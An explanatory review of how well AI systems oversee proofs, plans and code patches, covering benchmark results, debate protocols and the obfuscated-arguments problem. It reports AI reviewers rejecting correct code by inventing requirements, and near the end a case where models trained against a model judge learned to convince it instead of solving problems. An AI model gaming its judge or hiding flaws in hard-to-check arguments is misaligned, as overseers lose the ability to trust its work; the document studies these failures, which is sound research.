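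These were local flaws, since anyone could reject such a step from its premises and conclusion alone. The models made these errors while writing long proofs, although they could recognise them in isolation. The result is about writing proofs, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a model reviews a finished one.

In a separate task, Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested how well models review proofs. They took 300 correct proofs with a median length of about 72 steps and corrupted 53 of them, for instance by negating the conclusion of a step. Models had to decide whether each proof was correct and, if not, identify the first bad line.

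| Model | Corrupted proofs rejected | Bad line found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 75% |
| o3 | 75% | 52% |

GPT-5.2 also rejected 12% of the correct proofs, so its d′ was about 2.5. That is much better than any model did on plot holes, but GPT-5.2 still failed to identify the bad line in about a third of the corrupted proofs. Since it recognised every bad step of its own in isolation, the surrounding proof may have made these errors harder to find. Confirming this would require showing the same corrupted steps both alone and in context. Proof length did not seem to matter much, at least up to about 150 steps.

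Some of the problems behind these proofs contain real global inconsistencies. One family resembles a puzzle in which five guests at a party each say they shook hands with an odd number of the others. Any four of them can be right, but not all five. Five odd numbers add up to an odd total, but the true total must be even because each handshake is counted twice, once for each person. As in the row of switches described earlier, nothing looks wrong until someone combines all the statements.

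Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that models struggled to write proofs for such problems but did better when the hidden structure was a pattern of relations. In more than a dozen cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that a list of abstract formulas described a map-colouring problem. Checking finished proofs was easy for the strongest models in most families of problem. A finished proof breaks the global contradiction into small steps, and a reader can check each one against a few earlier lines. A later section discusses whether an overseer can always rely on this.

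### Plans whose steps undo each other

In automated planning, an action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) defines a valid plan as a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

Suppose that a tenant is moving house. At the start she has the key to her old flat, and her boxes are inside. Her goal is to have the boxes in the new flat and the key with the landlord. She plans four steps:

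| Step | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Return the key | She has the key | The landlord has the key | She has the key |
| 2. Collect a van | None | She has a van | – |
| 3. Load the boxes | She has the key and a van, and the boxes are in the old flat | The boxes are in the van | The boxes are in the old flat |
| 4. Drive over and unload | She has a van, and the boxes are in it | The boxes are in the new flat | The boxes are in the van |

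Each step is possible in some situation, and each helps with the move. But she returns the key in step 1 and doesn't get it back in step 2, so she can't carry out step 3. The same four steps would work if she returned the key last. An overseer that looks only at step 3 sees a sensible action. To catch the error, it has to keep track of what is true after each step.

A validator is a program that checks whether a plan holds together. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks that each action is properly written, that its preconditions hold in the current state, and that the goal is met at the end.

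But a validator needs someone to describe the task in formal terms, and models often get this wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that models' formal descriptions are usually well formed, but only about 25% to 34% of them describe the right task on the Planetarium benchmark. A validator would also pass the library's plan from the first section if the goal it received was to report the number of Sunday visitors.

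Language models did badly in early tests as validators. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), one model wrote plans for stacking blocks and another judged them. The judge was right about the final plan for 61 of 100 problems, and the published counts imply that it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans. This miss rate probably overstates how often the judge would accept invalid plans in general, because the system stopped as soon as the judge accepted a plan, and the counts exclude invalid plans that it had rejected and sent back for revision. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that models were poor at verifying and criticising solutions to reasoning and planning problems, and that results improved when a reliable external program checked the solutions.

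*ACPBench* (2024) compares parts and wholes more directly, using yes-or-no questions about whether a single action is possible in a given state and whether a whole plan is valid. Nine small open models averaged 63% on the single actions and 48% on the whole plans, and all nine did worse on the plans. But judging a whole plan requires judging many single actions, so a model that often gets those wrong would do worse on plans even if it had no particular trouble with wholes. Scores around 50% also suggest that these models were mostly guessing.

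Models have since become much better at writing plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that they now rival the best planning programs, but it still checks every plan with a conventional validator and discards those that fail. There appears to be no comparable test of models from 2025 or 2026 as judges of plans. A model that can write valid plans presumably knows a lot about what makes them valid, but the results on proofs show that a model's ability to write and its ability to judge can differ.

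Theory offers one possible reason why judging plans might be difficult. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) considers plans for a single switch, where one action turns it on, another turns it off and a third does nothing. To know whether the switch ends up on, a reader must find the last action that affected it, however many irrelevant actions follow. The paper shows that this task cannot be expressed in C-RASP, a simple formal language that researchers use to model what transformers (the networks behind language models) can learn to do on inputs of any length. The moving plan has the same structure, since step 3 depends on the last step that affected the key. But this limit applies to a model that answers at once, because a model that wrote down the state after every step would need to look back only one line.

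### Are flaws in the whole harder to catch than flaws in a part?

*ACPBench* is the only one of these tests that scores the same models separately on parts and wholes, and its result covers only small, old models. The evidence from stories supports the same conclusion, but indirectly. GPT-4o missed plot holes that it recognised when someone marked the lines, but it might have done the same with a local flaw, such as a sentence saying that a man is taller than himself. *FlawedFictions* contains no such sentences for comparison. *MathDebugger* labels contradictory and badly worded questions separately, so a hit rate for each would provide part of the answer. The event tests can't help because each of their flaws fits inside a single sentence.

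The results on proofs suggest a different problem, which is that models miss entirely local errors when the context is long. An overseer with this weakness could do badly on plot holes and invalid plans even if it had no special trouble judging whether an output holds together as a whole.

An overseer that judges small parts separately may still contradict itself. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* reports a test in which o4-mini put 20 items from ancient history in chronological order by comparing them one pair at a time, in both directions. Of its 380 answers, 28 conflicted with the single order that the researchers fitted to them. Such a model could check a timeline one pair at a time and approve claims that cannot all be true.

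## Do AI reviewers catch code that passes its tests but is wrong?

Software is a good place to study AI overseers because people can run a program and see what it does. Developers write tests that each run part of the program and compare the result with the right answer. But tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so a code change can pass them all and still be wrong. Teams use AI reviewers partly to catch such changes, and researchers have begun to measure how often the reviewers succeed.

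### How a wrong patch passes its tests

In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, AI agents try to fix real issues in open-source projects. An agent receives a description of the issue and a copy of the code, and writes a patch. The patch counts as a success if it passes tests from the project. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks, all in Python, that people screened for fairness.

The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can miss errors in a different one. One Django task concerns a "Save as new" button that copies a record. Because the copy is a new record, the button should appear for anyone with permission to add records, but Django showed it to users with permission to change them. One agent's patch required both permissions, so a user who could add records but not change them still would not see the button. The patch passed because the tests did not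 include such a user.

Agents can also write their own tests, but an agent that misreads the issue may repeat the mistake in both the patch and the test. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that compared AI-written tests with a benchmark's hidden ones. Among patches that passed the AI-written tests, 22% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33% of those by GPT-4o failed the hidden tests.

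Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, developed a method for strengthening a benchmark's tests. It starts from the official fix, which is the one the project's developers adopted, and uses GPT-5 for most of the work:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests for the issue. It then looks for tests that depend on incidental details of the official fix, such as the wording of an error message, and loosens them.
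2. A program traces which lines affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run yet.
3. GPT-5 writes altered versions of the official fix that are meant to contain a subtle error and still pass the original tests. Three model judges vote on whether each version really behaves differently from the official fix.
4. If a faulty version passes every test, GPT-5 writes a new test to catch it. If a version that behaves correctly fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

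Yu and colleagues applied the stronger tests to 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. About one in five (2,184) failed. The top agent's score on the benchmark fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

The altered fixes contributed much of the gain. Running more of the relevant lines raised the number of tasks with at least one newly failing patch from 190 to only 198, and adding the altered fixes raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking whether the result is right.

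Stronger tests can also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the new tests required details that only the official fix had. One test required a displayed value to be no longer than 42 characters because the official fix used that limit. They revised or removed these tests before calculating the figures above. Wu and colleagues point out that 53 is a count of tasks, so it doesn't show how many valid patches the tests would have rejected.

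People often can't settle which patches are wrong either. Wu and colleagues describe an audit called PatchDiff, in which 260 of 877 passing patches behaved differently from the official fix on some input. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but were uncertain about the other 51. In an older study, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements for each, and all five agreed on only 118.

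### Three reviewers at three levels of effort

The Django reviews used earlier to illustrate hit rates and false alarms come from a larger experiment by Shen and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each reviewed the same 90 patches at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The stricter standard, under which 55 patches were wrong and 35 were correct, came from SWE-ABS, with some corrections.

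The reviewers saw the issue and the whole project with the patch applied, and they could run code and write their own tests. They had no access to the internet, the official fix or the tests that determined the labels. The prompt told them to reject a patch only if it left a requirement unmet or had a functional defect that mattered.

In the table, the arrows run from low to medium to high effort. The d′ values are calculated from the published counts.

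| Reviewer | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | .67 → .47 → .45 | .06 → .06 → .06 | 1.1 → 1.6 → 1.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | .65 → .60 → .49 | .06 → .09 → .09 | 1.2 → 1.1 → 1.4 |
| Haiku 5.5 | .78 → .64 → .51 | .06 → .20 → .11 | 0.8 → 0.5 → 1.2 |

Even at high effort, every reviewer accepted about half of the wrong patches, though they rejected few correct ones. Roughly one in six Django patches that pass the original tests is wrong. At that rate, 83% of patches would be correct without review, compared with 91% of the patches Opus accepted at high effort.

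More effort seems to have made the reviewers better at distinguishing correct patches from wrong ones, whereas telling models that videos were AI-generated had mostly made them more likely to object. The d′ values for the patches are rough, though, because only 35 patches were correct. The drop in misses from low to high effort was statistically significant for Opus and Haiku, and narrowly missed significance for Sonnet. Opus made nearly all of its improvement by medium effort, and its verdicts at medium and high effort differed on only three of the wrong patches.

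Some acceptances at low effort involved almost no checking. Opus accepted 18 patches without reasoning before it answered, and 6 of them were wrong. Every review in the experiment that skipped this reasoning ended in acceptance. A reviewer can therefore have a low false-alarm rate because it checks very little, since a reviewer that accepts everything never rejects a correct patch.

### Did the reviewers fail to notice?

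The labels are the main weakness of this experiment. After collecting the reviews, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels and changed 11, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. The main conclusions were the same with the original labels. A harder problem is that a test can expose a real difference between a patch and the official fix in a case the issue didn't require the patch to handle.

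One of Yu and colleagues' examples shows how this could happen. A Django issue asked for a cleaner way to pass a database password to another program. The official fix converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches do not. Those patches fail the stronger tests because a password given as a number would cause an error. A reviewer might notice this and still reasonably accept such a patch because passwords are normally text.

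Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue required what the failing test checked. It answered yes for 6 of the 55 wrong patches, no for 32 and unclear for 14. The other 3 had no failing test, because the recheck had found them wrong by comparing them with the official fix. At high effort, Opus and Sonnet each accepted 1 of the 6 patches that failed a required test, and Haiku accepted 2. Each model accepted 17 or 18 of the 32 patches for which the issue may not have required what the test checked.

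Leaving out those 32 patches lowers the miss rates at high effort to .35 for Opus, .39 for Sonnet and .48 for Haiku. These rates are still substantial, but they come from only 23 patches, too few to confirm that more effort helps. One of the models under test judged what each issue required, and no person checked its judgements.

The reviewers also identified many of the defects they let through. At high effort, the three models together accepted wrong patches 80 times, and in 42 of those reviews the feedback named the defect that made the patch wrong. Adding the rejections that named the defect shows how often each model found it, regardless of verdict.

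| Reviewer | Defect named, low effort | Defect named, high effort | Rejected for that defect, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 23 of 55 | 36 of 55 | 22 of 55 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 25 of 55 | 34 of 55 | 22 of 55 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 21 of 55 | 33 of 55 | 17 of 55 |

Effort therefore seems to have helped the reviewers find, or at least report, more defects. But they often decided that a defect they had found did not matter. As in the experiments with scenes, detecting an anomaly did not always lead to an objection. Language models classified these reviews, again without human checks, so the exact counts are uncertain.

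Knowing the official fix did not appear to help Opus catch wrong patches. Given only the text of each issue, Opus reproduced 67% of the official fixes' lines that were not in that text, which suggests that it had seen many of the fixes in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it could reproduce the whole fix and 31% when it could reproduce only part. Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may compare a patch with the fix it remembers and accept the patch if the two are closely similar. This would resemble the partial matching that leads people to accept Moses on the ark. But the issues that Opus remembered best may also have been harder to review, and the comparison covers only 54 patches.

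Two of the three authors are involved in Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI model review code before a team accepts it. This gives them an interest in the subject, although their conclusion that no setting was a strong safeguard does not promote such tools. They registered the Opus analysis in advance, but not the Sonnet and Haiku analyses. All the patches came from one well-known project, so the results may not hold for private or unfamiliar code.

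### Reviewers often miss the same bugs

Adding a second reviewer catches few extra errors if both reviewers miss the same ones. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 13 of the same wrong patches, but they both missed 21. Some patches were evidently hard for both models, or had defects that neither treated as important.

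In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) compared five models from four companies on 150 code changes. They created 100 of these by inserting a known bug into a short piece of code, and took the other 50 from real bug fixes in eight open-source projects. All five models found something in 55 of the changes, and none found anything in 19.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models mostly detect the same bugs. They also report that combining two models made the results worse, but the figures for this can't be right. The pair is listed as finding a smaller share of the bugs than Claude Haiku 4.5 found alone, which is impossible because the researchers kept every finding from both models. Swapping the precision and recall columns doesn't help, because the pair would then have found more bugs than the two models could have found between them. The 19 buggy changes that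 every model missed are better evidence of a shared weakness, although the study doesn't describe what those bugs had in common.

The models did far worse on the real changes than on the inserted bugs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best F1 on both sets, .85 on the inserted bugs and .07 on the real changes. Kumar and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to the length of the changes. But no inserted bug was in a change of more than 40 lines, so the data can't separate the effect of length from other differences between the two sets.

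The labels for the real changes may also partly explain the poor results. Kumar and colleagues extracted them automatically by marking the lines that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, but some of those edits only tidied the code. Haiku did much better on a separate benchmark of 50 real changes in which people had listed 136 problems. It found 41% of them, and about a third of its reports matched a listed problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, found 22% of the problems.

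All 150 changes contained a bug, so the study can't show how often the models would flag correct code. One of its authors works for VibeOps, a company that sells AI code review, and all five models used that company's prompt.

### When reviewers reject correct code

An earlier study, Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), found the opposite problem. The study gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty solution. The models judged each solution from the task description and the code alone, without running anything. Depending on the prompt, they answered only yes or no, added an explanation, or added both an explanation and a corrected version. The table shows results for three of the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, with arrows running from the simplest prompt to the most demanding.

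| Reviewer | Correct functions rejected | Faulty functions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% → 59% → 73% | 2% → 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% → 34% → 36% | 2% → 1% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% → 23% → 34% | 9% → 7% → 5% |

These models rarely missed a bug, but they rejected many functions that had none. Asking GPT-4o to explain and repair the code made it reject nearly three quarters of the correct functions. With the simplest prompt, it had accepted only four faulty functions, so the added instructions could help it catch at most four more. They mostly made it more likely to reject any function, rather than better at telling faulty code from correct code.

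Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without an example to show it. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. On a second set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected more than half of the correct solutions even with the simplest prompt. Some of those rejections may have been fair, because a task description can have several reasonable readings and the reference solution follows only one of them.

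When a model correctly rejected faulty code, Jin and Chen also checked whether its explanation identified the actual bug. The models described the symptom correctly in more than 90% of cases, for example by saying that the function would return a wrong result. They named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

The reviewers in the Claude 5.5 experiment raised few false alarms, and these were of a different kind. Across all nine settings, they rejected correct patches 27 times, and the coders concluded that the claimed defect did not occur in only one of those cases. In 18 cases, the defect was real but was also present in the official fix. These reviewers were newer, were instructed to ignore minor faults, and could run the code (discussed in a later section).

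The two studies also tested very different bugs. Jin and Chen used faulty versions of short functions, while Shen and colleagues used only patches that had already passed a project's tests, which removes most of the obvious errors. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o had a d′ of about 2.6 on HumanEval, compared with 1.7 for the much more capable Opus 5.5 on the Django patches. AI reviewers can therefore tend to reject short correct functions and still miss half of the errors that survive testing, and neither result gives a general rate for AI reviewers.

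### Are these errors in a part or in the whole?

When a wrong patch passes its tests, we know that its error is hard to expose, but not where it lies. Some of these patches contain a local flaw, such as a single faulty line. Others conflict with code elsewhere in the project or leave out something that the issue calls for, and only these two kinds of error are clearly flaws in the whole.

Yu and colleagues came closest to sorting the errors. Two of them examined 100 of the patches that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. They classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. The other 18 were mostly small faults, such as using the wrong data type or mishandling an empty input. The sample consists of agents' errors, so it doesn't show which errors AI reviewers miss.

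Many of the logic errors could be local. The error in the "Save as new" patch is local, because a reviewer who knows what the button is for could reject the patch after reading the issue and a single condition in the code. Yu and colleagues did not record how much code someone would have to read to see each error, so the number of local errors is unknown.

Incomplete fixes are more like the library plan that had no step for finding out who the Sunday visitors were. In SymPy, a mathematics package, programmers can base specialised permutation classes on a general one, but operations on a specialised permutation returned an ordinary one. An agent corrected part of the main method that creates permutations but left other methods that still created ordinary ones. A reviewer who read only the changed lines would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was in lines the agent had not touched.

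But reviewers can spot some incomplete fixes without looking at the rest of the program. For example, one data format marks a missing value with the word "NO", in any mixture of capitals and lowercase. One of GPT-5's deliberately altered fixes accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and anyone who knew the rule could see the mistake in that line. So although 35 fixes were incomplete, the number of omissions that require a view of the wider program is probably lower.

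This classification has no separate category for conflicts with distant code, and SWE-ABS is poorly suited to finding them. It traces which lines matter to a patch only within the function or class that the patch changed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss cases where several parts of a project call the same function but rely on different assumptions about it. A patch that broke one of those parts could pass the stronger tests and count as correct, and a reviewer who objected would seem to have raised a false alarm.

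The PatchDiff audit gives a rough indication of how common such conflicts are. It ran all of the developers' available tests, not just those the benchmark used, and 68 of the 877 patches failed. Some of these presumably broke something elsewhere in the project, but others may have failed an additional test of the same function, so 68 is not a count of distant conflicts.

A patch can also remove a fault but break something the surrounding code is meant to do. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a crash in range(), a PHP function that lists the values between two endpoints. The crash occurred when one endpoint was a number and the other was an empty list. A cautious patch could raise an error if either endpoint is not text, before the code that handles text runs. This stops the crash and passes the older tests. But PHP deliberately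 accepts a number paired with a numeral written as text, such as 9.9 and "0", and the patched function would reject that pair.

The added check looks like good defensive programming, so a reviewer has to know what range() should accept to object to it. Le and colleagues found that AI-written patches often stopped a crash but failed the tests developers had added with their own fix, and that newer models were only slightly better. They did not test whether AI reviewers would catch such patches.

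Performance problems may be another example of work that is unfit as a whole. A program that sends a separate database query for every customer gives correct answers and runs well with ten customers, but may be unusable with a million. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, all five models found roughly 70% of the security problems, but four found none of the performance problems and the fifth found about 5%. The comparison included only 16 performance problems. Kumar and colleagues also point out that a code change alone rarely shows how much data the program will have to handle, so the models may have lacked this information rather than failed to put it together.

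An older paper, *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (Mhatre, Nader and colleagues, 2025), also found a contrast between short and long code. Three models recognised nearly all of a set of beginners' mistakes in short C++ programs but did worse on real bugs from large projects. The real bugs were also more complicated, so the comparison doesn't show whether the amount of surrounding code caused the difference.

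Shen and colleagues classified the problems that their reviewers raised when rejecting patches. Of 293 findings, 129 concerned logic and 20 concerned larger defects such as missing functionality. Nobody classified the missed defects in the same way, so we don't know which kinds reviewers overlook. The researchers have published every verdict and a description of what is wrong with each of the 55 patches, so someone could classify the defects as local errors, distant conflicts or omissions and calculate a miss rate for each. With only 55 patches, this would reveal only large differences between the rates.

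## Can an overseer judge the whole by checking every step?

An overseer can judge a whole formal proof by checking every step. Mathematicians write formal proofs in a language so exact that a program can check each step against the rules of logic. Every step must follow with certainty from earlier statements, so if the starting assumptions are true, the conclusion is too. In terms of the chain rule, each step has probability 1 given the earlier ones, so the product is 1 however long the proof is.

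On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Nobody had to understand the whole argument to know that it was right. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that one independent checker got through the whole proof in under half an hour. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), while still looking forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

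The checker itself must be sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean added four more checkers after people found bugs in the official one. One of the four comes with a formal proof of consistency. Several independent checkers accepted the Riemann proof, so a bug in one of them is very unlikely to matter.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A program can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

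People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the formal version covered only n = 4, a case that Fermat proved himself, Lean would accept every step of a proof that didn't prove the full theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of it before the proof existed, and experts had vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly.

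Other statements are much harder to check. The classification of finite simple groups now has a formal proof, but its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but an overseer that checked only whether Lean accepted the code could easily conclude that Lean had verified the paper's main theorem.

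### How small errors add up

Most work has no such guarantee for each step. If an argument needs 100 steps and each is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance is already below half at 69 steps. For a 95% chance that all 100 are right, each step would have to be about 99.95% reliable.

The chance that every step is right depends on whether mistakes are independent. Mistakes with a common cause tend to occur together, which leaves more outputs with no mistakes. If we know only that each of the 100 steps is 99% likely to be right, the chance that they all are could be anything from 0 to 99%. It would be 0 if every output had exactly one mistake, equally likely to be at any step.

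The overseer's own errors add up too. Suppose it checks each step separately, catches 90% of bad steps and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. That is a d′ of about 3.6 for single steps, better than almost any result in the earlier sections. If it rejects an output whenever it flags a step, and its errors are independent, it will reject 63% of sound 100-step outputs and 96% of outputs with one bad step, so its d′ for whole outputs is only about 1.4. If it required enough evidence before flagging a step that it rejected only 5% of sound outputs, it would miss more than a third of outputs with one bad step (assuming the usual bell curves). A proof checker avoids this problem because its error rate for each step is practically zero.

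### When nobody can find the faulty step

An overseer could save effort by having another AI system look for the bad step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge, who decides which one gave the most true and useful information. If one system defends a flawed argument, the other can point out the flaw.

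Debate could in principle handle arguments far too long to read. Suppose an argument has a million steps and one is wrong. If the critic repeatedly picks the half that contains the error, the debate reaches a single step after 20 rounds, and the judge has to check only that step. Neither side has to write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this may be essential, because a version of the argument simple enough for people to judge can be too long for an AI to produce.

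But the critic has to know which half to pick. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A debater defending a wrong answer could often give a long argument that both sides knew must contain a flaw, though neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is much harder. Suppose a debater claims it is prime, splits the possible factors up to its square root into a million ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the number is the product of two primes. The opponent can't identify the false one without finding a factor, and a judge who checks a few ranges at random will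 almost certainly find nothing wrong.

This example is unusually easy to see through, since a judge might accept that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones. Almost every step that a judge checks in an obfuscated argument is right, just as every step is in an honest one. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater, which was probably too much to ask of them.

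An output can have flaws that are hard to locate even if nobody meant to hide them. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function has bugs without being able to find one, and its author may not know where they are either.

### How prover-estimator debate works

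Brown-Cohen and Irving describe rules, developed with Georgios Piliouras, that don't require the critic to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of her argument is to be true.

1. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims that are meant to support it.
2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
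3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The judge checks whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims fit the one he gave for the claim they support. If they conflict in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains points and Bob loses them. If she predicted a conflict and was wrong, she loses points.
5. The chosen subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process with more points at stake.
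6. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true, and scores Alice's prediction against that.

Suppose Alice claims RSA-2048 is prime. She splits the possible factors into two ranges that are equally likely to contain a factor, and claims of each range that it contains none. Bob knows that exactly one range contains a factor, so he gives each subclaim a probability of 50% and gives zero probability to both being true. Alice picks one range and splits it again, and Bob gives each half a 75% chance of containing no factor. After 20 rounds, he is 99.9999% confident that the remaining range contains no factor. Bob never locates the flaw, but Alice doesn't know where it is either, so she gains nothing on average by claiming that his probabilities are too high or too low.

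The proof extends this idea to other arguments. When Alice defends a false claim, Bob can keep her expected score close to zero using only moderately more computation than she does. When she honestly defends a true claim, she can guarantee herself a positive score if her argument is stable. If Bob rates a true claim too low, he must eventually contradict himself or disagree with the judge, and the points Alice then wins outweigh her earlier losses. Her best overall policy is therefore to tell the truth, although the guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

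Stability means that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the main claim. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 true subclaims. Bob could rate each subclaim at 99% and the main claim at 37%, and his figures would be consistent. He would be badly wrong about the main claim but off by only one percentage point on each subclaim, so Alice would have almost no error to point to. In a stable argument, if Bob gave every subclaim 90%, the main claim might come out at 95%, because the subclaims would be separate pieces of evidence rather than steps that must all be true.

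Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) show the difference in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* with a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. If Alice says two thirds do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must be wrong or fail to support it, so checking a few at random will probably find a bad one. If she says 50 out of 99 do, a single bad paper reverses the result, and Bob may have to check all 50. The row of switches from the first section is as unstable as an argument can be, since changing any one claim reverses the verdict.

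### Objections and experiments

Without stability, a dishonest Alice still gains nothing, so the rules remain safe. But an honest Alice may be unable to win with a correct answer, which makes the rules less useful. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they leave open how often there is enough. Judges would also need a way to tell whether the evidence was independent.

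Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that the new rules don't solve the examples she and Christiano had started from. She pointed out that stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that depends on every step. Irving agreed that the field needs more experiments. He also said the result depends on Alice and Bob having similar knowledge, so it would not hold if Alice were a much stronger model.

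Li and colleagues have since proposed simpler rules for the same kind of argument. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities chosen to give him a good chance of picking a false one. Under these rules, honesty is each player's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no rules that use the judge only as a source of answers can do substantially better. Barnes's objection therefore seems to apply to debate more widely, at least as theorists have modelled it so far.

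Experiments have not yet tested the main promise. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play Alice and Bob on questions about long passages. Neither role clearly improved. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% and Alice's average score was mostly negative. Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou argue that the cause was a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training teaches, not just model size, though they also list model size as a limitation. Their debates were short and had no deliberately hard-to-find flaws, and they say the results don't refute the theory.

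Simpler forms of debate have done better. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) compared debate with a single AI arguing its case on problems in code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability. An overseer too weak to follow the arguments may therefore gain little from hearing both sides.

### Scoring steps and scoring outcomes

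An overseer can also judge only the result, for example by running a program or comparing an answer with the correct one. The table compares the two approaches on examples from this and earlier sections. The entries follow from what each kind of score takes into account, not from an experiment.

| Flaw | Scoring each step | Scoring the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant returns her key before she loads the boxes | Found if the overseer tracks who has the key | Found, because the boxes never arrive |
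| A came before B, B before C and C before A | Missed if the overseer scores each statement alone | Found only if the contradiction affects the result |
| The library never asks who its Sunday visitors are | Missed, because there is no bad step to score | Missed if the outcome is the number of visitors |
| Two mistakes in a calculation cancel out | Found | Missed, because the answer is right |
| A researcher calculates hundreds of statistics and reports the most surprising one | Missed if the overseer checks only the calculations | Missed unless someone repeats the study with new data |

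Li and colleagues mention the last case as a way an AI researcher might break an unwritten rule. Every calculation could be correct and the reported figure accurate. The fault lies in how the researcher chose that figure from among hundreds of others, so an overseer needs to know about the others to catch it.

Outcome scores work best when someone can measure the outcome that matters. Otherwise, a model may have to judge it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained models on competition mathematics, using another model's verdict on each solution as the reward. The judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct solutions peaked early and then fell. The models had learned to convince the judge instead of solving the problems.

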